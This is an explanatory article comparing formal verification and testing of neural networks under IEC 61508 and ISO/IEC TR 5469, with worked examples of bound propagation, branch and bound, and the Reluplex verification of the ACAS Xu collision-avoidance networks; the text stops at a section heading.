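# Formal verification and testing of neural networks: what each can establish and which methods scale

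## The four methods and an international report's judgement of them

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Neural networks are now used in equipment that can injure people, such as automated vehicles and factory robots, so engineers have to check them before anyone switches the equipment on. The two broad ways to do this are formal verification and testing. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a component meets a precise requirement for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Testing means running the component on chosen inputs and examining the output. It shows what the actual software did on the actual machine, but only for those inputs.

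Much of the vocabulary for such checks comes from IEC 61508, a functional safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on a protective function, such as a machine's emergency stop, working correctly. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) explains that the standard applies to all kinds of industry. The standard grades protective functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4, and its third part lists techniques for developing and checking their software.

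In January 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical report that assesses each technique on this list for use with AI. Engineers usually cite the report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), by its number, TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. The report describes performance testing, model-based testing and interface testing as applicable to AI, and formal verification as "hardly possible for the whole AI system". How much that verdict means depends on what the four terms cover and which parts of an AI system the committee had in mind.

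### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, and mathematically it is a function

y = f(x, w)

where x is the input (say, the brightness values of a camera image), y is the output (say, "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian") and w is a long list of numbers, the weights or parameters. The form of f is simple. Layer after layer, the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a small non-linear step, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. Everything specific to pedestrians sits in w, and nobody writes w. A training program starts from random weights, runs the network on labelled examples, measures the errors with a formula (the loss function) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions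 the developers freeze the weights and ship the result.

In a conventional pressure cut-out, the requirement is to close the valve above 10 bar, one line of code does this, and an inspector can point to both. In a trained network, no individual weight corresponds to a requirement, and usually there is no written specification that states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. TR 5469 says that the choice of training data, together with the loss function, takes the specification's place. Its example is the goal of detecting every pedestrian on the road, where the first difficulty is listing what a pedestrian can look like, including a person in a wheelchair. The same table also points to existing standards for person-detecting sensors that do break the task down, to the level of how many pixels or samples must return a value within a tolerance, whatever technology does the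 detecting. The lack of a specification for a learned component is therefore not inevitable.

### The four methods

The first edition of the part of IEC 61508 that describes the techniques (IEC, 2000) has entries for three of the four methods. The current edition, published in 2010, added model-based testing.

**Formal verification** appears in the report as formal proof, which shows that a program is correct without running it. The engineer writes a precondition, which holds before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The proof uses rules of logic to derive the postcondition from the precondition and shows that the program terminates. For example, a routine that limits a motor's torque might return 0 for requests below 0, 400 for requests above 400, and the request itself otherwise. The postcondition is that the output lies between 0 and 400. A proof with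 one line for each of the three cases establishes this for every possible request, so testing could add no further assurance about that property.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network meets a specification. It returns "proved", a counterexample (an input in the stated set for which the network violates the specification), or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound.

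A sound verifier can fail to prove a true property. Suppose a component computes x − x for x between 0 and 1, and the property is that the result never exceeds 0.5. The result is always 0, so the property holds. But a verifier that bounds the two terms separately, without accounting for the fact that they are the same x, can establish only that the result lies between −1 and 1, so it returns "unknown". If it splits the range at 0.5 and bounds each half separately, the result must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which proves the property. Complete verifiers for neural networks commonly rely on this kind of splitting, and each further split can double the number of cases.

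**Performance testing** in IEC 61508 concerns load, time and memory. One technique is stress testing, in which the tester sends more demands per second than in normal use, enlarges the database, runs connected devices at their fastest or slowest, and in the extreme case does all of this at once. In another, the tester checks response times and memory use under average and worst-case conditions. In a third, the tester extracts every stated or implied performance requirement from the requirements documents and attaches at least one measurement to each. For a fire-alarm panel, a test might check whether the siren still sounds within two seconds when two hundred detectors report smoke together.

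**Model-based testing** generates tests, and where possible their expected results, from a test model, which is an explicit description of expected behaviour, inputs or environment. For example, researchers have published a model of the onboard function in the European Train Control System that monitors whether a train exceeds its permitted speed. The model is written in SysML, a diagram language for engineering. A tool can use such a model to work out sequences of speeds and the reaction that should follow each, then run them against the real controller. Speed takes too many values to try them all, so the tool groups those that the model treats alike and picks representatives from each group.

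**Interface testing** looks for errors in the values that pass between parts of a program. IEC lists several levels of thoroughness: all interface variables at their extreme values; each variable at its extremes with the others at normal values; every value of each variable with the others at normal values; every combination of values; and the specific conditions relevant to each call of a subroutine. For a routine that reads four sensors, each giving a whole number from 0 to 255, and sixteen on-off switches, testing each variable at its two extremes takes 40 runs, and testing every value of each variable takes 1,056. Testing every combination takes 2^48 runs (about 280 trillion), or about 326 days at a ten-millionth of a second per run. IEC notes that testing every combination works only for small interfaces.

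Assessors do not expect all of this for every product. CASS, a scheme for assessing conformity with IEC 61508, publishes a guide to the standard's 2010 edition (CASS, 2023). The guide lists performance and interface testing of software modules as requirements at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and formal methods for the software architecture as a requirement at SIL 4. It also grades evidence by rigour. A formal proof of correctness earns R3, and automatic model-based testing earns R2, provided someone can show that the test model is complete with respect to the design specification. If a proof demonstrably covers what certain module tests check, the developer may drop those tests, but never the performance tests. This exception makes sense because a proof that the torque stays below 400 does not show how long the routine takes.

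### Two words with two meanings

In model-based testing, "the model" is a separate test model, not the trained network that the term nearly always refers to in machine learning. The test model serves as a test oracle, which determines whether an observed output is correct. Somebody has to build it from knowledge that does not come from the network, because a network checked against its own outputs would pass every time.

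The term "performance" causes more confusion. When machine-learning engineers report a network's performance, they usually mean its accuracy, the share of held-out test examples it gets right. IEC 61508 puts that measurement under a different heading, probabilistic testing, which estimates a failure probability from a set of test cases. If a pedestrian detector misses 30 of 10,000 test images, the estimated failure probability is 0.3% per image. This estimate is useful only if the test images resemble what the detector will meet in use. The committee therefore asks for a target probability, a defined test set and a systematic specification of that set.

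In probabilistic testing, if a component fails with probability p on each demand and the demands are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 5%. So 300 runs without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the component fails on fewer than one demand in a hundred, and IEC gives the same figure. A stricter bound of one in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence takes 690,000 runs. For continuously running software, Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, calculated that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million hours with 95% confidence takes three million failure-free hours of testing, or about 342 years. CASS requires probabilistic testing only at SIL 4, and adds that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability in practice.

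The two headings can overlap. A developer could list "99% accuracy" as a performance requirement, and the IEC's entry would allow it. TR 5469 also uses "performance" in both senses. Its tables use "performance testing" in the IEC 61508 sense, while its clause on metrics discusses the performance of AI systems in the machine-learning sense. In the main text, the committee writes that better accuracy suggests better quality but is generally not enough to ensure the required safety properties. A reader who misses this could easily take the tables, which list performance testing as applicable to AI, as an endorsement of accuracy scores as safety evidence.

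### The verdicts

Table A.5 of IEC 61508-3 lists ten techniques for testing and integrating software modules. Table A.5 of TR 5469 adds a third column for AI. The entry in that column for every technique except formal verification is "Applicable to AI technology elements as well", sometimes with a comment.

| Technique | What it checks in IEC 61508 | Verdict for AI in TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic testing | Failure probability, estimated from many runs | Applicable |
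| Performance testing | Load, response time, memory, stated requirements | Applicable |
| Model-based testing | Agreement with a test model | Applicable |
| Interface testing | Values passed between parts | Applicable |
| Formal verification | Correctness for all inputs, by proof | Possible to some level, hardly for the whole system |

Table A.5 gives no reason for the last verdict, but Table A.9, on software verification, gives one. The executable code is so large that formal analysis works only for portions of it.

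This is an odd reason to give for a neural network. The code that runs one can be short, since it repeats the same multiplications and additions millions of times, but the list of weights and the space of possible inputs are large. The committee seems to have known this, because in a later table on modular design it calls lines of code the wrong measure for machine learning and suggests counting nodes, connections or layers. Code size is a sounder reason for the rest of the software that a network needs. Egawa and Mariani, presenting a late draft of the report, showed an AI system as a stack, with the application and the machine-learning framework at the top, followed by the trained model and its compiler, libraries of calculations, machine code and hardware. Proving the whole stack correct would be an enormous job even if the network were trivial.

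This reading makes the verdict weaker than it sounds. A proof about the network alone, as a mathematical function, falls under "some level is possible", so the successes of network verifiers do not contradict the table. This reading also means that the table does not show how high that level is.

A single row for formal verification is also too broad. Ladkin complained that the labels in IEC 61508-3 mix the very general with the very specific, and that "formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques, from ways of writing specifications to ways of checking machine code. His complaint also applies to TR 5469, which takes its rows from that standard. The IEC has gone further with proof for software in general. In August 2024, seven months after TR 5469, it published *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), a specification on mathematical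 and logical techniques for establishing exact properties of software.

### Which parts of an AI system the verdicts cover

TR 5469 is a technical report and its Annex A, which contains the tables, is informative. It illustrates how one might read IEC 61508 for AI and obliges nobody to do anything. (Requirements are a matter for the successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440.)

The committee sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is technology that developers can build and review with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, no such methods were known when the report came out. One product can contain several classes. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, for example, the C++ libraries underneath a neural network count as Class I, while the deep learning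 model on top is more likely to be Class II or III.

A note at the start of Annex A restricts it to Class I, the elements that existing standards can already handle. Its tables list the tests in an existing standard as "applicable" to those elements. This is close to true by definition, and it is no evidence that the same tests work on a trained network.

The tables also cover items outside that scope, and the verdicts on those items are less favourable. Several entries distinguish code that is independent of the use case, such as the CUDA C++ libraries that run calculations on graphics chips, from the trained models, which depend on the use case. Coding standards apply to the libraries but are "very difficult" for the models. The report does not reconcile its two entries on dynamic analysis and testing, which means running the software and observing it. Table A.5 lists the technique as applicable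 without qualification, but in Table A.9 it applies to the libraries and can be more difficult for the models.

The relevant clause for trained models is clause 9, which the committee wrote for Class II systems. Clause 9.2 lists five problems, most of which hinder testing at least as much as proof.

The first problem is the missing specification. Without one, a verifier has nothing to prove and a tester has no expected result to compare with. The second is that developers cannot isolate the effects of changes to the training data. In ordinary software, engineers usually design each safeguard so that they can check it on its own. But if developers add night-time images to fix a neural network's weakness at night, the retrained network may also behave differently by day, so earlier test results are weak evidence of how it will behave. The third problem is test coverage. Testers of ordinary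 software rely on a rough match between the structure of the problem and the structure of the code, so that exercising every branch of the code exercises most of the cases that matter. Most learned components lack this match, and the committee concludes that many existing techniques, including some in the safety standards, are inefficient for them or "even not effective at all".

The other two problems are unpredictability (people cannot foresee the network's results, even though the calculation is deterministic) and drift, the gradual change of the world away from the training data. Despite drift, a proof about a fixed network stays true for its stated set of inputs, though the inputs that arrive may increasingly fall outside that set, whereas a failure rate measured in testing can become wrong.

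The committee is also less dismissive of analysis in Clause 9 than in the annex. It describes two routes for a data-driven model. One is to analyse the trained model until people understand its behaviour, which the committee calls the more difficult route. The other is to examine how developers chose the data, trained the network and tested it. The committee adds that if the first route succeeded completely, the model could in theory move into Class I. The classes therefore describe what engineers can currently show about a component, so better methods of analysis could move an unchanged network into a different class.

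### Four senses of "scale"

People usually shorten the verdict in Table A.5 to "formal verification does not scale", which can mean at least four things. An image classifier that reads 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, for example, takes 150,528 numbers as input, each from 0 to 255. A common property to verify is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for all inputs within a small distance of a given input.

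One sense is the number of parameters. A verifier may cope with ten thousand weights and run out of memory at ten million.

The size of the problem also depends on how many inputs may vary. A controller that reads five sensor values has five, and the classifier has 150,528 if every colour value may change. If an analyst lets only a small patch of the picture vary, the problem becomes much smaller, even though the network is the same.

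The size of the input region also matters. If each colour value can move up or down by one step, it can take three values, and the number of images in the region has about 72,000 digits. With eight steps, it can take seventeen values, and the number has about 185,000 digits. No tester could run every image in either region. A verifier analyses the whole region at once, but its bounds get looser as the region grows, so a proof that succeeds at one step may well fail at eight.

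Finally, properties differ in breadth. Local robustness concerns only pictures close to a given one, while "the network recognises every pedestrian" concerns all pictures with a pedestrian in them. Nobody has managed to write down that larger set as a formula, and neither a faster verifier nor a smaller network helps with that.

Published results for verifiers differ greatly depending on which of the four a researcher increases. A proof for a network with millions of weights may cover only tiny changes to one photograph, while a proof for a small controller can cover every state in which the machine may operate.

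Testing scales differently because the 300 clean runs that bound a failure probability at 1% are enough for a network of any size with any number of inputs, although each run takes more computation on a larger network. The tester also needs a sample that represents real use and an oracle to judge each output, and both are harder to obtain for broader properties. Table A.9's explanation, the size of the executable code, is closest to the number of parameters and omits the other three.

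## The case for formal verification and how it works

A three-line proof established the torque limiter's output range for every possible request. Advocates of formal verification want the same kind of result for trained networks because a test shows only what a network does for one input. A controller's inputs are mostly continuous quantities such as distance and speed, so there are always more inputs between any two test points, and a network that behaves well at both points may still misbehave somewhere between them. A proof covers every input in a given region.

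Advocates also point out that a proof, unlike a failure rate estimated from test runs, does not depend on a representative sample. If the property holds for every input in the region, it holds regardless of how often each input occurs or whether an attacker chose it.

Formal verification is already used on an industrial scale for ordinary software. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe its use in aircraft, where the certification standard DO-178C has accepted sound formal methods as evidence since the 2010s. The program analyser Astrée checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms. Engineers use another tool, Frama-C, to prove properties of individual functions in place of some unit tests, and a solver completes 95% of the proof steps automatically. Urban and Miné stress that these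 tools do not handle learned components.

In one respect, a neural network is easier to verify than a program. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, so tools for ordinary software have to give up full automation, generality or completeness. The difficulty comes largely from loops, which may run for any number of steps. A standard feed-forward network has no loops and performs the same finite list of operations on every input. A fully automatic and complete verifier is therefore possible, and several exist, though they may take too long to finish.

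### The problem and its dual

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a property P of outputs. The claim to prove is

for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

The input set X and the output property P correspond to the precondition and postcondition in ordinary program proof, as *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) sets out. For local robustness, X contains every image in which each colour value lies within ε of its value in a given photograph, and P is the requirement that the correct class gets the highest score. For a controller, X is usually a box, with one range for each sensor reading.

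Most verifiers work on the dual problem, the search for a counterexample:

is there an x in X for which P(f(x)) fails?

If the answer is no, the original claim is true. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual labels for the two answers, SAT (a counterexample exists) and UNSAT (none exists). UNSAT is therefore the desired result, which confuses many newcomers.

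Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. The claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs, so whoever accepts it has to trust the verifier or check a record of its reasoning.

A network small enough to verify by hand shows how the methods work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
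h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neurons h1 and h2 each compute a weighted sum and then apply a ReLU. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5.

If the property were y ≤ 1.5, a simple search would refute it. Suppose the search starts at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0, where y = 1. Near that point y = 2·x1, so a search that follows the slope uphill raises x1 until it reaches the edge of the box at x1 = 1, where y = 2. The same search finds no violation of y ≤ 2.5, but that doesn't prove the bound holds throughout the box.

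### Interval bound propagation

The proof method that needs the least computation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and the range of each input is known. z is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the upper end of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the lower end. It is smallest when these are reversed. A ReLU then turns a range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). Every step keeps all the values that can occur, so the final range contains every possible output, which makes the method sound. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

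In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is greater than 2.5, the verifier returns "unknown".

The bound is too high because, as in the x − x example, the two terms depend on the same inputs. h1 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, and h2 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, so no single input gives both maxima. The method adds them anyway, and in a deep network this kind of excess builds up from layer to layer.

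### Linear relaxation

The remedy is to carry linear formulas in terms of the inputs through the network along with the ranges. Weighted sums keep these formulas linear, but a ReLU can make them nonlinear because its graph bends at zero.

If the range of z lies entirely above zero, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and engineers call the neuron active. If the range lies entirely below zero, the neuron is inactive and returns 0. In both cases the formula stays exact. Only a neuron whose range runs from a negative l to a positive u is undecided. For such a neuron the verifier replaces the bent graph by two straight lines, one above it and one below:

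α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5z + 1. Substituting it for both neurons gives

y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. The bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5.

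The choice of α matters for lower bounds. With α = 1 for both neurons, y ≥ 2·x1, which guarantees only that y is at least −2. With α = 0, the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. Nobody can pick good slopes by hand for thousands of neurons, so the strongest current verifier, α,β-CROWN, chooses them with a family of methods named after CROWN, a 2018 algorithm. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the α part adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, until the bounds are as tight as it can make them.

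The error that a relaxed neuron adds is largest at the bend, where it equals −l·u/(u − l), or 1 in the example. If the inputs could vary only between −0.1 and 0.1, the largest error would be 0.1. In a realistic network, many neurons would also stop being undecided, because a small region is less likely to straddle the bend. Both effects make small input regions easier to verify.

The same procedure applies to a second layer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a network with the same first layer as this one and a second layer containing the neuron ReLU(h1 + 3·h2). The neuron's true maximum is 6. Intervals give an upper bound of 8, and the two upper lines give 7. Another neuron computes ReLU(−h1 + 2·h2). Because h1 has a negative weight, an upper bound on the sum has to use the lower line for h1. The property to be proved is that the network's first output is never smaller than its second.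 The relaxation puts the first between 0 and 7 and the second between −17.4 and 0, so the property holds. The proof uses only the first output's lower bound and the second's upper bound, which are exact because both outputs are 0 at x1 = −1, x2 = 0. The other two bounds are loose, but this doesn't affect the proof.

Neither intervals nor relaxation is complete on its own. In the example, y never exceeds 2, but a verifier using the upper lines given above would return "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5 no matter how long it ran.

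### Branch and bound

To close the gap, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. A natural choice is to split on whether an undecided neuron is active or inactive, since the verifier can represent the ReLU exactly in either case.

To check whether y ≤ 2.5, the verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem, which is 3. Because this is above 2.5, the verifier splits on the sign of x1 + x2.

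1. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0. The relaxation of h2 gives y ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1, which is at most 2. This case is finished, and the verifier never has to ask whether h2 is active.

If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2, and y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. At x1 = x2 = 1 this bound is still 3, so the verifier has to split again on the sign of x1 − x2.

2. If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.

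3. If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.

The three numbered cases cover every input, so the property holds. They also give the true maximum, 2, which the network reaches at x1 = 1 for any x2.

This procedure, called branch and bound, is complete for ReLU networks if the verifier solves the last cases exactly. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, only linear formulas and constraints remain, and it can use linear programming, a standard and efficient method, to check whether a counterexample satisfies them all.

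The price is the number of cases. Each undecided neuron has two possible states, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations. The example has two undecided neurons and four combinations, and needed only three cases because the first one closed early. Such savings need not be enough. Take m copies of the example, each with its own two inputs, and add up their outputs. The true maximum is 2m, and the relaxation gives 3m. To prove that the sum never exceeds 2m + 0.5, the verifier must resolve every copy, since one unresolved copy leaves the bound at 2m + 1 or more. Each copy takes three cases and they multiply, which makes 3^m in total: 59,049 for ten copies, and about 4 × 10^71 for the 150 copies that add up to 300 neurons. A person would see at once that the copies share no inputs and would prove them one by one. Plain branch and bound does not exploit this. (The exponential worst case is not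 just a weakness of this algorithm, since the problem is NP-complete.)

A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the range of x2 into four slices of width 0.5, plain intervals can prove y ≤ 2.5, because in a slice from a to b they give y ≤ (1 + b) + (1 − a) = 2.5. Proving y ≤ 2.01 would take 200 slices, and no number of slices would prove y ≤ 2, even though it is true. With n inputs, cutting each range into k pieces produces kⁿ regions. Input splitting therefore suits controllers with a handful of inputs but is infeasible when every pixel of a photograph can vary.

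Much of the progress in these tools has come from resolving cases earlier. Assuming that x1 + x2 ≥ 0 rules out half the input square, and the β part of α,β-CROWN uses such constraints when computing bounds. This does not help in the example, because the troublesome corner is in the remaining half. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a later addition, which discards parts of a case's region where no counterexample can exist, cut both problem size and running time by more than half in one application to control systems. Elsaleh and colleagues store each combination of neuron states found to be impossible. These combinations remain impossible when the verifier checks a smaller input region of the same network, so it can skip them. This made their experiments up to 1.9 times faster.

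### The older encodings

Before dedicated verifiers existed, researchers translated the whole network into constraints and gave them to a general-purpose solver. One kind of solver handles mixed-integer programs, in which some variables may take only whole values. Each undecided neuron gets a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. For a neuron with z between −2 and 2, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2δ, h ≤ z + 2(1 − δ).

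If δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. If δ = 0, the first and third force h = 0. The encoding is exact, so the method is complete, meaning that the solver gives a definite answer if it finishes.

If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ 0.5z + 1, which is the upper line from the earlier relaxation. A mixed-integer solver starts from this relaxed problem and then branches on the switches, so it also performs a kind of branch and bound, with bounds that are slower to compute but often tighter.

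The other kind is the SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. Each neuron becomes an either-or statement: either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the poor scaling of this approach to the ReLUs. Without them, a network is a list of linear formulas, which linear programming handles easily. The either-or statements force the solver to work through combinations of neuron states, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as neurons are added. SMT encodings are complete as well, but before 2017 dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

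### Reluplex

Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University (2017) built Reluplex, an SMT solver that treats the ReLU as a basic operation and delays case splits as long as possible.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. Simplex gives every variable a provisional value, looks for one outside its permitted range, moves it back, and adjusts the others so that all the equations still hold. It repeats this until every variable is within its range or it reaches a contradiction. Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, the value before the ReLU and the value after it, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relationship. Once every variable is within its range, it looks for a neuron whose two values violate that relationship and repairs one of them. It splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only if that neuron has needed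 repair five times.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The solver must determine whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, and the equations then require the first neuron to return 0.5. The value before that neuron's ReLU is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5 to match. The equations then set the input to 0.5 and the value before the second ReLU to −0.5, for which the second ReLU's output of 0 is already correct. All the constraints now hold, so the solver has found a valid input without splitting on either ReLU.

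Two further techniques keep the search small. First, the solver keeps tightening the range of each variable, and a neuron whose range no longer includes zero needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was enough to decide the rest. Second, when the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which split caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

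The Reluplex paper first compares Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple questions, each of which had a solution, with a limit of four hours per question. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, and Yices and MathSat answered two each. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi quickly answered the three questions it could solve without case splits and ran out of time on the other five. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

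### The aircraft networks

The main test was a prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its designers had computed the best advice for many situations and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table while taking up less than 3 megabytes.

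There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

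Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties, each with an exact range for every input.

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
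| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
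| 9. Intruder near, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

In total, the solver completed 130 proofs and found 36 violations in about 244 hours of computation, leaving five cases open. The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network. Three hundred neurons have 2 × 10^90 combinations of states, so the solver avoided checking almost all of them individually.

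Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks, where the size of the region could greatly affect proof time. Around one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness when each input value could change by up to 0.01, and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, when each could change by up to 0.1. Around another input, it proved robustness for changes of up to 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05.

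*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) soon presented a faster verifier, Neurify, which uses linear relaxation and was up to 5,000 times faster than Reluplex on these properties. In the 2026 competition, which applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and so has 186 cases, Ladner and colleagues allowed each tool 116 seconds per case. Three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding violations in 47. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, therefore takes at most 116 seconds, which is at least 1,500 times faster. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on a graphics processor. But nnenum, which used only ordinary processors, also settled 183 cases, although it got one wrong.

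The same results show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, uses gradients to search for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without any splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties but not the other 85.

### What the proofs say about aircraft

Property 3 shows why advocates value these proofs and how little each one covers. It applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, and when the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Under these conditions, 42 networks never give "clear of conflict" the best score.

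This region makes up about one forty-millionth of the space spanned by the full ranges of the five inputs. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Of that many inputs drawn at random from the full ranges, probably none would fall in the region. Real test campaigns deliberately include head-on encounters, but even they check only separate points. The proof covers every point in the region, but nothing outside it.

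The proof does even less to show that the aircraft avoid a collision. At those speeds they approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in under a second. A strong turn that began instantly would move the aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. Any of the four turn advisories satisfies the property, even one in the wrong direction. The property is a useful check for a gross error, and a network that failed it should not be trusted, but proving that the network never advises "clear" here is far from proving that the aircraft do not collide. That would require following the aircraft as it moves and receives one advisory after another, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

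Property 1 has a similar weakness. It limits the score of "clear" to 1,500 when the intruder is far away and slow, but a score under 1,500 isn't necessarily the lowest of the five. The network could therefore satisfy the property and still advise a turn.

The violations were at least as informative as the proofs. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the fault lay in the property, and the researchers later decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 exposed a real error, an input for which the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the solver found an exact case of it.

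All this work concerned an early prototype. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* mentions plans to install ACAS Xu in more than 30,000 aircraft, but that does not imply that the verified networks would be installed. The proofs apply only to 45 networks with specific weights. They also assume exact arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding errors in their solver kept them from guaranteeing soundness.

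The plan was to fix the error under property 8 by retraining the network. Retraining changes the weights, so earlier proofs about the network no longer apply and the verifier has to run again. In 2017, verifying a single property could take hours. The 2026 tools verify all five properties that apply to that network in less than ten minutes, fast enough to repeat after every round of training.

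## The case for performance testing and what its numbers can show

Testing is attractive mainly because people can recognize things they can't define exactly. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but nobody can write down the exact range of inputs that counts as "a photograph with a pedestrian in it". A verifier needs that kind of definition, and for the aircraft networks somebody had to specify an exact range for each of five inputs before it could start. A tester needs only inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Each test takes one run of the network, however many weights it has, and the tester doesn't need access to the weights, which helps when a supplier keeps them secret.

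Testing also runs the real component. The proofs for the aircraft networks assumed exact arithmetic, whereas a test includes the effects of rounding errors, the compiler and the chip. Tests can also turn up failures that nobody thought to specify. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put 544 questions that people find easy, many with an image, to 18 language models. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading the image, most often a position, a direction or the number of objects. The researchers found this without defining "misreading an image" in terms of pixels.

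### Load, response time and memory

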